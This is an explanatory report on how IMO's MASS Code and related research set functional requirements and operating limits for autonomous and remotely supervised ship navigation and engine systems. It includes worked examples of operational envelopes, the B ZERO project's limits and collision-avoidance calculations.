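# Automation and human supervision in ship navigation and engine systems: setting functional requirements by operating scenario

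## Who runs a ship today, and what automation changes

Ship automation uses control systems to do work that seafarers once did by hand, chiefly steering and keeping to a route on the bridge and running engines and generators below deck. Almost every large merchant ship has some automation. Officers on board monitor the equipment and step in when it fails or meets conditions it was not designed for, and on a few ships people ashore now do part of the monitoring. A specification for such a ship therefore has to cover the people's work as well as the equipment's. It also has to allow for different operating conditions, since a division of work that is safe in mid-ocean may be unsafe when approaching a harbour.

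### Watches and the master

Officers run a ship at sea in shifts called watches, often four hours on and eight hours off. The officer in charge of the navigational watch keeps a lookout by sight, hearing and radar, checks the ship's position against the planned route, and judges whether any vessel nearby is on a collision course. If one is, the officer alters course or speed under COLREG, the 1972 international collision regulations. The officer also answers the radio, monitors the weather, and calls the master early when visibility drops or the traffic becomes hard to interpret.

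The engineer on watch looks after propulsion, electrical generation, the steering gear and the many pumps that serve them. Much of the work is noticing signs of trouble, such as a slowly rising bearing temperature, a leak or a change in the sound of a pump. The engineer also carries out speed orders from the bridge and warns the bridge before doing anything that will cut power. The warning matters because stopping an overheating engine to save it may remove the thrust the navigator needs to avoid a collision.

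The master is always responsible for the ship, the people and the cargo, even when asleep. Watch officers act for the master without taking over that responsibility. The company that manages the ship must leave the master overriding authority on safety.

Automatic equipment has done part of this work for decades. An autopilot repeatedly compares the gyrocompass heading with the heading the officer has set, moves the rudder in proportion to the error, and eases it as the bow swings back. A track control system also uses the ship's position to hold a planned line over the ground. Neither system accounts for other ships. When these systems are in use in dense traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous situations, SOLAS, the 1974 treaty on ship safety, requires that the crew be able to take manual steering immediately and that the officer have a qualified helmsman available without delay. This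 is an early example of a requirement that varies with the operating scenario, which is the combination of voyage phase, traffic, weather, equipment condition and manning.

In the engine room, an alarm system compares many temperatures, pressures and levels with set limits. An alarm sounds when a reading crosses its limit, and if the duty engineer does not acknowledge it in time, the system alerts more of the crew. For the most dangerous faults, such as a loss of lubricating-oil pressure, the system automatically slows or stops the engine. Because of these safeguards, flag states let many ships leave the engine room unattended for periods, usually at night, with an engineer on call.

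### Automatic, autonomous, remote, uncrewed

An autopilot is automatic because it holds a value that a person chose, whereas in an autonomous function the system makes that choice. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, defines "autonomous" in its new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code). The final text is in the annexes to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Under the code, equipment is autonomous if it has been designed and verified to determine control actions under specified conditions without human intervention. Control actions include acquiring information, analysing it, making decisions, and carrying them out.

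Read literally, that definition also covers an autopilot, which sets rudder angles with nobody touching it. The preamble to IMO's Code excludes ships that merely have more automation than usual; a "MASS" is a ship with autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew on board would otherwise perform. An autopilot could still fit that description, because it replaced a helmsman. The Code also applies only where the flag state's administration considers compliance with other instruments impracticable or insufficient. This condition excludes the autopilot more clearly, because SOLAS already covers one supervised by an officer. The drafters of SOLAS did not have in mind a system that itself selects the turn to avoid a collision. The boundary thus depends partly on the technology and partly on the flag state's judgement, and a designer working close to it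 would do well to ask the administration early.

Whether a ship has people on board is a separate question from who or what controls it. The Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, intended for autonomous operation, entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew on board. The Finnish car ferry *Falco* navigated autonomously on the outward leg of a demonstration trip in December 2018. On the return leg, a captain in Turku, about 50 kilometres away, controlled it remotely. Guests were on board in both directions. The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a 15-metre research trimaran, crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with nobody aboard. Mechanical faults diverted it to the Azores and later to Halifax because there was no engineer on board to fix them. "Remotely operated" therefore does not mean "uncrewed", and an uncrewed ship may run autonomously, under remote control, or switch between the two.

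Moving people ashore is hard to reconcile with the watchkeeping rules. The STCW Convention, the 1978 treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, requires the navigational officer to be physically present on the bridge or in a directly associated location, such as the chartroom. Under IMO's MASS Code, a flag state's administration may treat a remote operations centre (a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions) as directly associated with the bridge, or as part of the machinery space, even if the centre is in another country. The main volume of IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records one delegation's objection that nobody yet had enough experience of such centres to decide the point. The paragraph stayed in, worded as a permission to the flag state.

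The master's role changes less. In announcing the Code, IMO (2026) stressed that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. The adopted text, however, allows the master to work from a remote operations centre only if no one is on board; otherwise the master should be on the ship. Several masters may take responsibility in turn during one voyage, but only one at a time, and each needs enough time to become familiar with the ship's situation before taking command.

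### Who sets the requirements

IMO's member states negotiate the treaties and codes, but the flag state, not IMO, inspects and certifies ships. The flag state is the country where the owner has registered the ship. In IMO texts, "the Administration" means the flag state's maritime authority. Most flag states delegate much of the technical work to classification societies such as ABS, DNV and Lloyd's Register. These independent bodies write detailed rules for hulls, machinery and control systems and send surveyors to check ships against them.

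Under the MASS Code, too, the Administration, or a society it has recognised, surveys the ship and issues a MASS Safety Certificate. A remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. IMO notes recurrent audit findings about how flag states oversee the societies, and the view that outside reviews of the societies cannot replace that oversight. Weak oversight matters more for autonomous ships than for ordinary ones because so much in the Code depends on what a particular Administration finds satisfactory.

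### How a goal-based rule works

Goal-based rules specify what a ship must achieve and leave the means open, whereas traditional, prescriptive rules specify details such as the number of pumps or the thickness of a plate. IMO writes goal-based rules in layers, starting each chapter with a goal. Under the goal, functional requirements state what a system must achieve for the ship to reach it. Expected performances, where IMO has written any, give more specific criteria for meeting the functional requirements.

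The navigation chapter of the MASS Code gives a short illustration:

- **Goal:** to provide for safe navigation.
- **Functional requirement:** the navigation system should safely execute the voyage plan, with appropriate monitoring.
- **Expected performance:** the system should follow the planned route within pre-defined limits of allowable deviation.

This functional requirement sets no limits in metres. The applicant has to propose and defend them. A limit suited to a dredged channel would be needlessly tight for an ocean crossing, so a requirement of this kind is incomplete until someone ties it to a scenario.

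IMO allows a design to comply with a functional requirement in two ways. The design can meet every expected performance listed under the requirement, or a reviewer can confirm that some or all of it already satisfies the relevant provisions of other IMO instruments, in which case the expected performances apply only to the rest. The Administration may also agree to waive whole chapters that do not apply to the ship, such as the chapter on remote operations for a ship that has none.

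Strictly, only Part III of the Code, which holds the chapters on navigation, machinery and other specific functions, is goal-based, though press and industry accounts usually describe the whole Code that way. IMO describes Parts I and II, which cover matters such as certification, risk assessment and manning, as prescriptive. The layered structure suits technology that is still changing, but it moves work from the rule-writer to the approver, and two flag states could accept different deviation limits for the same channel. During the committee's debate, some delegations pointed out that many developing countries are short of the technical expertise needed to oversee these ships.

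### The standing of the MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 by resolution MSC.595(111), with effect from 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall". It supplements SOLAS and the other mandatory instruments, and a ship that uses it must still comply with them.

The Code applies to cargo ships within the scope of SOLAS chapter I, in practice those of 500 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and to any remote operations centre that serves them. It does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. It also excludes all three ships named above, because *Falco* carries passengers, *Mayflower* is far too small, and *Yara Birkeland* trades between Norwegian ports. However, the resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller autonomous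 ships as far as practicable, and a flag state is free to use it for domestic ones.

The revised road map that IMO annexed to the committee's report has the binding Code entering into force on 1 January 2032, five and a half years after the voluntary one took effect. Published dates vary, and MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* gives the voluntary period as "at least two years", which is true but could suggest an earlier date. Adoption is due in 2030, along with a new SOLAS chapter XVI to give the Code legal force. Until then, IMO plans an "experience-building phase", in which governments collect and analyse data from ships using the voluntary text while the binding text is being drafted. The road map also schedules an assessment of whether the draft is mature enough, which could lead IMO to revise the 2032 date.

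That revision is a real possibility. IMO records that several delegations thought 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group conceded that the date was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption. SOLAS amendments normally come into force on a four-year cycle, so missing 2032 would probably delay entry into force until 2036. The group also ran out of time to discuss how the experience-building phase should work, and left that to the committee's next session.

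The road map's timetable still stands as of 5 December 2026, because that session has not yet taken place. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), the letter convening it, gives the dates as 14 to 18 December. The draft instructions for the session's working group cover the framework for the experience-building phase, a reporting template, a data repository and requests to other IMO bodies, but not a revision of the road map's dates.

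### Why one label for a whole ship is not enough

Before the Code there was a scale. For a review of its existing treaties, completed in 2021, IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees:

1. Ships with automated processes and decision support, where seafarers on board operate and control the systems. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with seafarers ready to take control.
2. Ships that people control from another location, with seafarers on board who can take over.
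3. Ships that people control from another location, with no seafarers on board.
4. Fully autonomous ships, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale served its purpose of sorting treaty provisions, but it has two faults as a basis for requirements. It mixes what makes the decisions with where the people are. The second and third degrees differ only in crewing, and the fourth does not specify crewing. It also assigns one degree to the whole ship. IMO noted at the time that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a single voyage.

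Consider an invented but unremarkable cargo ship with a reduced crew, an autonomous collision-avoidance system, and an engine that specialists ashore can run.

| Function and phase | Who or what acts | Who supervises | Nearest degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, leaving harbour | Helmsman | Officer on the bridge | One |
| Collision avoidance, open sea | Software | Officer on the bridge | Four by what decides, one by crewing |
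| Main engine, open sea | Remote operator ashore | Engineer on call on board | Two |
| Collision avoidance, coastal waters in fog | Officer on the bridge | Master | One |

Any single degree of automation assigned to this ship would be wrong for most of the voyage. Worse, neither an investigator nor the officer coming on watch could tell from it who was supposed to be watching the radar in the fog.

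The scale is still in use. MarineLink describes autonomous ships as ranging from automation with crew on board, through remote control with or without crew, to full autonomy, which is almost the same as the old list. Kei (2026), a vice-president of ABS writing in *MASS Momentum*, instead describes a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. This is closer to practice, but it still places each ship at a single point on a line, and describing the invented ship above takes a table.

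The adopted Code uses the term "mode of operation" and has no list of degrees of autonomy. A mode of operation is the condition under which a ship's functions run, whether autonomous or remotely operated, with or without persons on board. IMO does define a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", which may have encouraged confusion about whether the Code has such a list. The description of each mode has to identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which people or software carry them out, who supervises them, where all of these are located, and what other systems and personnel take part. The Code applies to each autonomous or remotely operated function, even on a ship with a full crew.

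Modes may change from one phase of a voyage to the next. The concept of operations, the document that describes the ship for approval, must give the procedure and criteria for each change. The limits on each mode belong in the operational envelope, which describes what the whole ship can do safely and under what conditions.

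## Operating scenarios: describing the conditions a requirement applies to

Anyone writing a requirement for a mode of operation has to specify the operating scenarios it applies to. In the MASS Code, IMO uses four terms to describe these conditions: voyage phase, concept of operations, operational envelope and operational design domain. It does not define "operating scenario" itself.

A voyage phase is a part of the voyage that typically begins when the ship's geographical surroundings change recognisably, or when an operation starts or ends. For example, a new phase begins when the ship leaves a river for the open sea or starts unloading. Conditions can also change within a phase, such as when fog sets in or a pump breaks, so most requirements need a more detailed description than the phase alone.

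Under chapter 8 of IMO's Code, the concept of operations covers the envelope, the technical design of the ship and any remote operations centre, the communication links, and how people monitor, control and intervene. Every step of approval is based on this document, which needs to be re-evaluated after any change to hardware, software, operation or management.

The operational envelope covers the whole ship, while an operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system works as intended. These conditions include the state of the equipment as well as the sea and the weather. For example, the design domain of a collision-avoidance system might include "at least one of two radars working".

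On paper, the concept of operations contains the envelope, and the envelope includes the design domains of all relevant systems, but the conditions themselves do not nest this way. A radar may work in winds that would keep the ship in port, and a camera may be useless in fog in which the ship can still operate safely. The envelope is better understood as the set of combinations of conditions in which the ship as a whole, including its people, can operate safely. If it were the overlap of all the design domains, any system that left its domain would also take the ship out of its envelope, and IMO states that this need not happen.

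### What the envelope has to contain

IMO lists the following contents:

- the ship's functions and states, and its use cases
- the geographic area, including communications coverage and traffic conditions
- environmental limits
- operational limits for the different modes of operation during a voyage
- the use and management of those modes, including the division of tasks between people and systems
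- any other factor with a significant effect on operations

A template in annex 2 adds examples. Weather limits may cover wind, sea state, visibility, water depth, current, and day or night. Connectivity limits may cover latency, bandwidth and automatic switching to a backup link. The traffic example allows no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles in certain scenarios, and the applicant has to supply X. A plain count also doesn't distinguish an anchored tanker from a crossing ferry, so most applicants would probably need to describe how the other ships are moving as well.

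In the record attached to the ship's certificate, the applicant describes each mode for each phase of the voyage and each function. A separate table lists the environmental, geographical and operational limits, and any differences in them between modes or between normal and degraded states. The form has no obvious place for a limit that depends on two conditions at once, such as fog and dense traffic.

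### Approving a place or approving conditions

The geographic area is the most disputed item on the list. Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, argued against tying approval to it. They observed that under existing guidelines a ship is approved for particular operations in a particular area, so a new route or a new owner may mean a costly re-approval. The car industry's design domains can describe types of condition, but they leave out what the human has to do. This matters because most autonomous ships will depend on people for part of their control. Rødseth et al. therefore proposed approving a general envelope that describes conditions and includes the division of responsibility.

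Their worked example is a voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway. The outward trip has ten legs and port operations, and the return adds ten more. They reduce these twenty to six use cases, each of them a range of values for variables such as traffic density, speed and depth of water under the keel. The envelope O is the union of the six ranges:

O = U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U₆

For each function, the designer then divides O into regions and assigns the work in each region to people, automation or both. The regions for each function must cover all of O without overlapping, so that it is always clear, for example, who is navigating. The example has three functions (energy production, cargo handling and navigation) and eight regions in all.

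To move the ship, the operator describes the new route as a set of new use cases. If each of them lies wholly inside one of the old ones, the new envelope lies inside the old:

if every new V has some old U with V ⊆ U, then O(new) ⊆ O(old)

Suppose an approved use case allows waves of up to two metres in daylight. Operating in a fjord with 1.5-metre waves passes the test by day but fails it at night. The test is slightly stricter than necessary, because a new use case that falls partly within one approved use case and partly within another fails even though every condition in it is already approved. The operator can avoid this by splitting the new use case into parts that each fit within one approved use case.

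Rødseth and colleagues compared six sets of guidelines, one from the Norwegian Maritime Authority and five from classification societies, and found that all but Bureau Veritas's required the operating area to be specified. The premise that approval was tied to geography is therefore well supported. The cost of re-approval is less certain, since they give no figures. Under the adopted Code, a change of operation requires repeating only the affected part of the risk assessment, and the Administration may decide how much work that involves, so the cost of moving a ship to the next fjord could differ greatly between flags.

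IMO nevertheless kept the geographic area in the list. JSTRA's *Risk analysis procedure for autonomous ships*, from Japan, also includes the sea route among a system's "assumed conditions of use". Some characteristics of an area, such as communications coverage or traffic density, are easy to express as variables, but local rules are harder. Under the Code's template, the applicant identifies these rules.

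The premise about cars is true of the design domain by itself. The definition from SAE, the American engineering society, reproduced in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), lists environment, geography, time of day, traffic and road features, but not the driver. DGITM (2022), the French transport directorate, cites a definition for automated lane-keeping in which the domain is where the system operates "without any intervention by the driver". But Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, points out in its explainer *Operational Design Domain* that an accurate description of a driving feature needs its automation level as well as its domain. The level determines what the driver must do, so the car industry records the human role separately from the domain.

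The premise is therefore overstated, but the conclusion still holds. One automation level can describe one driver's role, but on a ship several people, on board and perhaps ashore, share several functions. IMO included the division of tasks in the envelope, much as Rødseth and colleagues proposed. It also asks that the design documents for each system's domain state the "extent of human interaction".

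Rødseth and colleagues place fallback conditions outside their envelope, as the Code does. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) later summarizes the envelope as a design domain plus the capabilities of human operators and fallbacks, which could mislead a designer about where fallback conditions belong.

### How B ZERO set its limits

B ZERO, a German research project that presented its results in 2023, had to quantify these conditions. It aimed to let the bridge of a crewed ship go without a watchkeeper for up to eight hours. Ugé and Hochgeschurz (2021) describe in *Learning to Swim* how the project reached its specifications. The team began with the available data sources and noted what was missing. It then wrote out the duties of the human officer, the master and the software, basing the software's duties closely on the officer's. Finally,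 it worked out when the software should not be in control, and those restrictions became the design domain.

The team identified the restrictions by searching the literature, sending a questionnaire to six project partners and holding two workshops. Four of the six had nautical experience, averaging 14 years. This work produced a preliminary domain with 15 factors, each with a required response and, where the team had settled one, a critical value. "Take over" means the officer assumes control at once. "Evaluate" means the officer comes to the bridge, looks at the situation, and either takes control or picks one of the manoeuvres the software proposes.

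| Factor | Critical when | Officer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Force 8 or above | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Evaluate |
| Close approach, own ship must give way | Predicted to pass within 1.5 nautical miles, in 12 minutes or less | Evaluate |
| Close approach, other ship must give way | Same distance, in 15 minutes or less | Evaluate |
| Water under the keel | 50 metres or less | Take over |
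| Next area reserved for human control | 12 minutes away or less | Take over |
| Traffic density | "Heavy", not yet defined | Take over |
| System failure | Any one of twelve systems, including radar, GPS and steering gear | Take over |

These values come from expert judgement. Ugé and Hochgeschurz acknowledge that the values reflect human capabilities more than the limits of the system. Some are very cautious; the depth limit alone rules out most of the southern North Sea.

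The software could not easily judge some phases, so the team had people label them during voyage planning. Shallow waters, areas with a shore-based vessel traffic service, dangerous areas and areas of expected bad weather were labelled "autonomy-incapable", and the software had to hand over the watch before the ship reached them. The team also wanted the master to be able to adjust many of the critical values, because a roll period that is worrying for one ship is normal for another. This is sensible seamanship, but under the later MASS Code a design domain should be based on a risk assessment, and the master's changes could depart from it. One solution would be to let the master tighten limits but not relax them.

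Ugé and Hochgeschurz also tried to turn the limits into a grade of autonomy, using three groups of parameters:

- Environment: wave height, wave direction, wind speed, visibility and time of day.
- Traffic: the number of ships nearby, and the distance and time to the closest approach.
- Own ship: roll and pitch, speed, water under the keel, voyage phase, and distance off the planned track.

Software that may operate in a wider range gets a higher score. The scores are plotted on the axes of a spider chart, and the area of the resulting polygon is measured. The three results are then combined with manning, control mode and sea area in a final six-axis chart, whose polygon area gives a grade from "assistance" to "full autonomy".

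They acknowledge that a ship with moderate scores throughout can get the same grade as one with a mix of high and low scores. Another problem is that the polygon's area depends on the order of the axes. With three scores of 5 and three of 1 on six axes, the area is about twice as large when the 5s are side by side as when they alternate with the 1s. A designer would do better to work from the limits themselves and leave the grade out of the specification.

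Fraunhofer CML led the project, and its newsletter, *News 3.23* (2023), reports that the partners installed the system on a ship and tested it in real runs. The system used radar, cameras and AIS, the radio broadcasts ships use to identify themselves. The officer took over when the ship entered heavy traffic or made a port call, and the system requested help when a situation was unclear. The newsletter gives no figures for how often that happened.

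In *Bernhard Schulte participates in the research and development project B ZERO*, Lennart Swoboda, head of autonomy at BSM, the shipowner among the partners, says that the system is designed for the open sea, where there is less traffic, but that crews most need relief in dense traffic. The conditions that are easiest to include in a design domain may therefore be those where automation helps the crew least.

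### One ship in five scenarios

An invented ship makes it easier to compare scenarios. The *Alder* is a 140-metre container ship on short coastal routes between three countries. Its crew of eight includes the master, two other deck officers and two engineers. A navigator and an engineer on watch at a remote operations centre ashore can monitor the ship and operate its navigation and engine. The autonomous navigation system uses two radars, AIS and cameras. The ship has one main engine, and its machinery space is unattended at night.

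| Scenario | Voyage phase | Traffic and weather | Equipment | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Sea passage at night | Few ships, clear, moderate wind | All working | Remote navigator supervises; deck officer and engineer on call on board |
| Busy strait | Transit of marked traffic lanes | Ships ahead and astern, ferries and small craft crossing | All working | Deck officer on the bridge; engineer on call |
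| Port approach | Dredged channel | Tugs and harbour traffic, crosswind | All working | Master, deck officer and pilot on the bridge; engineer in the control room |
| Engine fault | Coastal passage at night | Light traffic, wind blowing towards the shore | Main engine overheating | Deck officer on the bridge; engineer asleep but on call; remote engineer sees the alarm |
| Lost data link | Sea passage at night | Few ships, clear | No connection to the remote centre | Deck officer on call; nobody ashore can see the ship's data |

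An engine fault or a lost link can occur in any phase, so a scenario has to specify the phase in which it happens. Losing the link during a port approach is a nuisance when the master, an officer and a pilot are on the bridge, but on the open sea at night it cuts off the only person supervising. An engine fault is more serious near shore, because a ship drifting towards land may not have time for repairs that it could usually make in mid-ocean.

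### Fog on the open sea and in the strait

Suppose the *Alder* is in the open-sea scenario when fog cuts visibility to half a mile. The cameras need two miles, so they are outside their design domain, but the radars still work. Under IMO's rule this is a degraded state as long as the ship as a whole can continue within its envelope, and the Code treats degraded states as part of normal operation.

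Whether the ship is within its envelope depends on what the cameras were for. A small fibreglass boat reflects radar poorly and may carry no AIS, so the cameras may have been the only means of detecting it. If the design domain of the navigation system as a whole requires working cameras, that system has left its domain too, and the officer on call has to come up and navigate. The ship is still inside its envelope if the envelope includes a mode for this. It should include one, because an envelope should cover all reasonably foreseeable degraded states, and fog at sea is certainly foreseeable.

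The fog also changes which collision rules the software has to apply, even though nothing in the software has failed. As Ugé and Hochgeschurz point out, visibility matters because the rules depend on whether another ship is in sight.

In the strait, the same fog and the same blind cameras could take the ship outside its envelope, since small craft are crossing and there is less room to turn. Separate limits for visibility and traffic cannot express this difference. A visibility limit strict enough for the strait would stop the ship needlessly at sea, and one loose enough for the sea would let it carry on through the strait. The envelope has to state combinations, for example:

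- Open sea, cameras blind, both radars working, no more than three ships within six nautical miles: autonomous navigation may continue at reduced speed with an officer on the bridge.
- Strait, cameras blind: the officer navigates at reduced speed and the system only advises.

The ship and the numbers are invented, but a usable limit would take this form. It also resembles the union of use cases that Rødseth and colleagues proposed.

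The radars also need their own check. IMO wants the risk assessment to consider foreseeable events that can affect more than one system at once. Heavy rain is one such event because it obscures the view of cameras and clutters radar screens.

### Conditions that nobody listed or noticed

All of this assumes that someone has thought to include the relevant conditions, such as fog. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that it is impossible to list every conceivable driving situation, and there is no reason to think the sea is simpler. Rødseth and colleagues likewise acknowledge that ensuring an envelope is complete still requires research. Their subset test has the same weakness because it compares only the variables that someone chose to include.

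A specification should state outright whether conditions it does not mention are included or excluded. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes a car-industry format, OpenODD, with two settings: a restrictive one that excludes anything the author has not specified, and a permissive one that includes it. Under the restrictive setting, an applicant who forgets to mention sea ice has no permission to sail in it. The operator loses some voyages, but the omission does not put the ship at risk. IMO leans toward the restrictive setting in its software principles, which say that the use of software should not go beyond the concept of operations.

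*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* recommends building the description in rounds and adding detail only when the need for it becomes clear, which can keep the list from growing without end. On the *Alder*, the fog analysis would add "camera state" to the traffic limits and leave the cargo limits unchanged.

Excluding ice from the operating conditions, however, works only if someone or something on the ship can recognise ice. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, guidance on the safety of autonomous vehicles, asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe within its defined conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state. Detection is the hardest of these to show for a condition that nobody foresaw. IMO requires a system to be able to detect whether it is within its design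 domain, and an alert to sound when a critical system has left its domain or is about to. But the B ZERO team set a visibility limit of three miles before it knew how the system would measure visibility. This would hardly matter with an officer on the bridge, who could judge visibility by eye.

Software can look for unfamiliar conditions directly. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) presents a method for recognising states unlike those in a vessel's data. The method suits any level of autonomy if there are enough operational data, but a new ship on a new route has few. Because unfamiliar states are not necessarily dangerous, such a detector will raise some false alarms and is best used alongside explicit limits.

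People can catch some of what the software misses. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) sorts encounters by who detects the hazard, including one case where only the operator does and another where the hazard goes unnoticed. On the *Alder*, the remote navigator cannot notice anything if the data link is lost, so the onboard checks have to be good enough without the navigator.

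For each limit in the envelope, the specification should state what measures it, how accurately, how early the alert comes, and what condition the system defaults to when the measurement is missing. For example, if the *Alder*'s visibility sensor fails, the system should operate as if there were fog.

None of this catches a condition that has no set limit and no sensor to measure it. The geographic area that Rødseth and colleagues wanted to drop is useful here. A new ship confined at first to waters its operator knows well will avoid many conditions that nobody thought to write down, and the Administration can widen the area as experience accumulates.

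## What navigation automation must do

Software can handle any part of navigation, depending on the mode of operation, so each part needs its own requirements. Chapter 16 of IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* divides navigation into four sub-functions: voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring. A ship must meet the requirements for a sub-function only if its owner plans to run that sub-function autonomously or remotely.

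The navigation system as a whole must keep working in all the conditions that the operational envelope allows, and its commands must not conflict with those of other systems. A person must be able to override it immediately, and the ship needs another safe way to navigate if it fails. IMO gives no numbers for these requirements or for the four sub-functions. Some older equipment standards do contain numbers. For collision avoidance, for example, IMO's performance standard for integrated navigation systems refers to the radar standard. But IMO wrote those standards for equipment that informs an officer, and a specifier now also needs criteria for the judgements the officer used to make.

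### Voyage planning

A planning system takes in the ports, the ship's draught, charts, tides and weather forecasts. It computes the waypoints and a speed for each leg, checks the depths and hazards along the route, and outputs a plan for the master.

IMO distinguishes a system that receives a finished voyage plan from one that writes its own. The receiving system must confirm to the master that the plan has arrived correctly and be able to validate it. It must not use the plan, or any modification of it, until the master has verified and approved it. A system that writes plans needs all the nautical and hydrographic data for the voyage and must present the plan in a form that the master can approve.

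Both kinds need "a means to ensure that the voyage plan is safe", and the specifier has to add numbers to that requirement. For the *Alder*, the invented container ship of the previous section, these might be at least two metres of water under the keel on every leg at predicted low tide, and charts no more than a week out of date. A tester can then plant errors in 500 otherwise sound plans, for instance by moving a waypoint across a shoal, and count how many the system accepts. It should accept none that would put the ship aground.

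### Situational awareness

The software uses radar, AIS, cameras, and data on position, depth and weather. It detects objects, matches radar echoes with AIS reports from the same ship, tracks each object, and predicts where it will be in the next few minutes. It then produces a list of objects with their positions, courses, speeds and types.

IMO expects the system to maintain "adequate" situational awareness by continuously monitoring all the information needed for safe navigation, analysing it, and making the results accessible. Testing whether that awareness is "adequate" requires a list of what the system must detect.

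*Process map for autonomous navigation* (Bruhn, Burmeister and colleagues, 2013) lists what navigation automation must do for MUNIN, a European project on uncrewed ships. The system must detect ships, buoys, floating debris and people in the water by radar and, separately, by camera. Data passed to another process must carry a time frame, which helps prevent the ship from acting on an old position. Most entries cite the COLREG, SOLAS or STCW provision they are based on, and each table ends in a row of dots to show that it is incomplete. The list is a good starting point, but it gives no detection ranges or error rates and covers only the deep sea.

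A specifier has to add, for each class of object:

- the range by which the system must detect it, in a stated visibility and sea state
- the share of approaches in which it must do so, such as 99 in 100
- the number of false objects allowed per hour
- the greatest permitted age of a track

The classes matter because a system that finds every tanker at 12 nautical miles may still miss a fibreglass boat at two.

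### Collision and grounding avoidance

The avoidance software, often called the planner, uses the tracked objects, the chart, and a model of how the ship turns and stops to work out which objects pose a risk and what COLREG requires. It then compares possible manoeuvres and outputs a new course or speed. IMO expects the decision to be timely, to stay within safe operating limits, and to be based on a risk assessment. The manoeuvre must not create a new situation with intolerable risk, for example by turning the ship away from a ferry and onto a sandbank.

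The usual measures of risk are the closest point of approach (CPA), which is how near two ships will come if both hold course and speed, and the time until that happens (TCPA). Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **w** its velocity minus one's own. The distance between the ships after time t is |**r** + **w**t|, which is smallest when t equals TCPA:

TCPA = −(**r** · **w**) / |**w**|²

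CPA = |**r** + **w** × TCPA|

A negative TCPA means that the ships are already drawing apart.

Suppose the *Alder* is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another ship, four miles east and five miles north of it, is heading west at 9 knots. Writing east first and north second:

**r** = (4, 5) and **w** = (−9, 0) − (0, 12) = (−9, −12)

TCPA = (36 + 60) / (81 + 144) = 0.427 hours, or 25.6 minutes

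CPA = |(4 − 3.84, 5 − 5.12)| = |(0.16, −0.12)| = 0.2 nautical miles

That is about 370 metres, less than three lengths of the *Alder*. The other ship is on the *Alder*'s starboard side, so under COLREG the *Alder* has to give way and should avoid crossing ahead. On its present course it would cross ahead. A 30-degree turn to starboard takes it behind the other ship, but how far behind depends on when it turns. The distances below are for an instantaneous turn.

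| The *Alder* turns | Distance between the ships at the turn | New CPA |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 6.4 nautical miles | 1.8 nautical miles |
| After 12 minutes | 3.4 nautical miles | 0.9 nautical miles |
| After 20 minutes | 1.4 nautical miles | 0.25 nautical miles |

A requirement for avoidance therefore needs a tracking accuracy as well as a passing distance and a latest time to act, which B ZERO set at 1.5 nautical miles and 12 minutes. If the software's estimate of the direction of relative motion is off by a small angle, the error in CPA is roughly the range times that angle in radians. An error of three degrees at 6.4 miles shifts the CPA by about a third of a mile, which is more than the 0.2 miles in the example. At 1.4 miles, the same error shifts it by less than a tenth of a mile. The calculation is therefore least reliable at long range, when it is best to turn, and a planner that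 delays the turn until the estimate is certain will turn late.

The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Use of electronic navigational aids* warns that a wrong heading or speed fed to a radar plotting aid can cause serious errors in its output. An experienced officer might notice that the plot doesn't match the view from the window, but an automated planner might not. Tests of a planner should therefore include a drifting gyrocompass and a faulty speed log.

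### The same function in three scenarios

How far away the system has to detect a ship follows from how fast the two are closing and how long the response takes:

detection range = closing speed × time needed + passing distance

The time needed includes the time to confirm the track, choose a manoeuvre, call a person if the mode of operation requires one, and turn the ship. The update rate also depends on the passing distance. A reasonable rule is that the other ship should move, relative to one's own, no more than a tenth of that distance between updates. With invented but plausible figures for the *Alder*, the results differ widely.

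| | Open sea | Busy strait | Port approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed | 35 knots | 28 knots | 14 knots |
| Time needed | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Passing distance | 1 nautical mile | 0.5 nautical miles | 50 metres |
| Detection range | 12.7 nautical miles | 4.2 nautical miles | 0.5 nautical miles |
| Longest update interval | 10 seconds | 6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The open sea requires the longest detection range, chiefly because the 20 minutes allow for an officer on call to reach the bridge. A fishing boat closing at 20 knots would have to be detected at 7.7 miles, but radar cannot be relied on to find a small fibreglass hull that far away. In waters with such boats, either the software must act without waiting for the officer or the officer must already be on the bridge.

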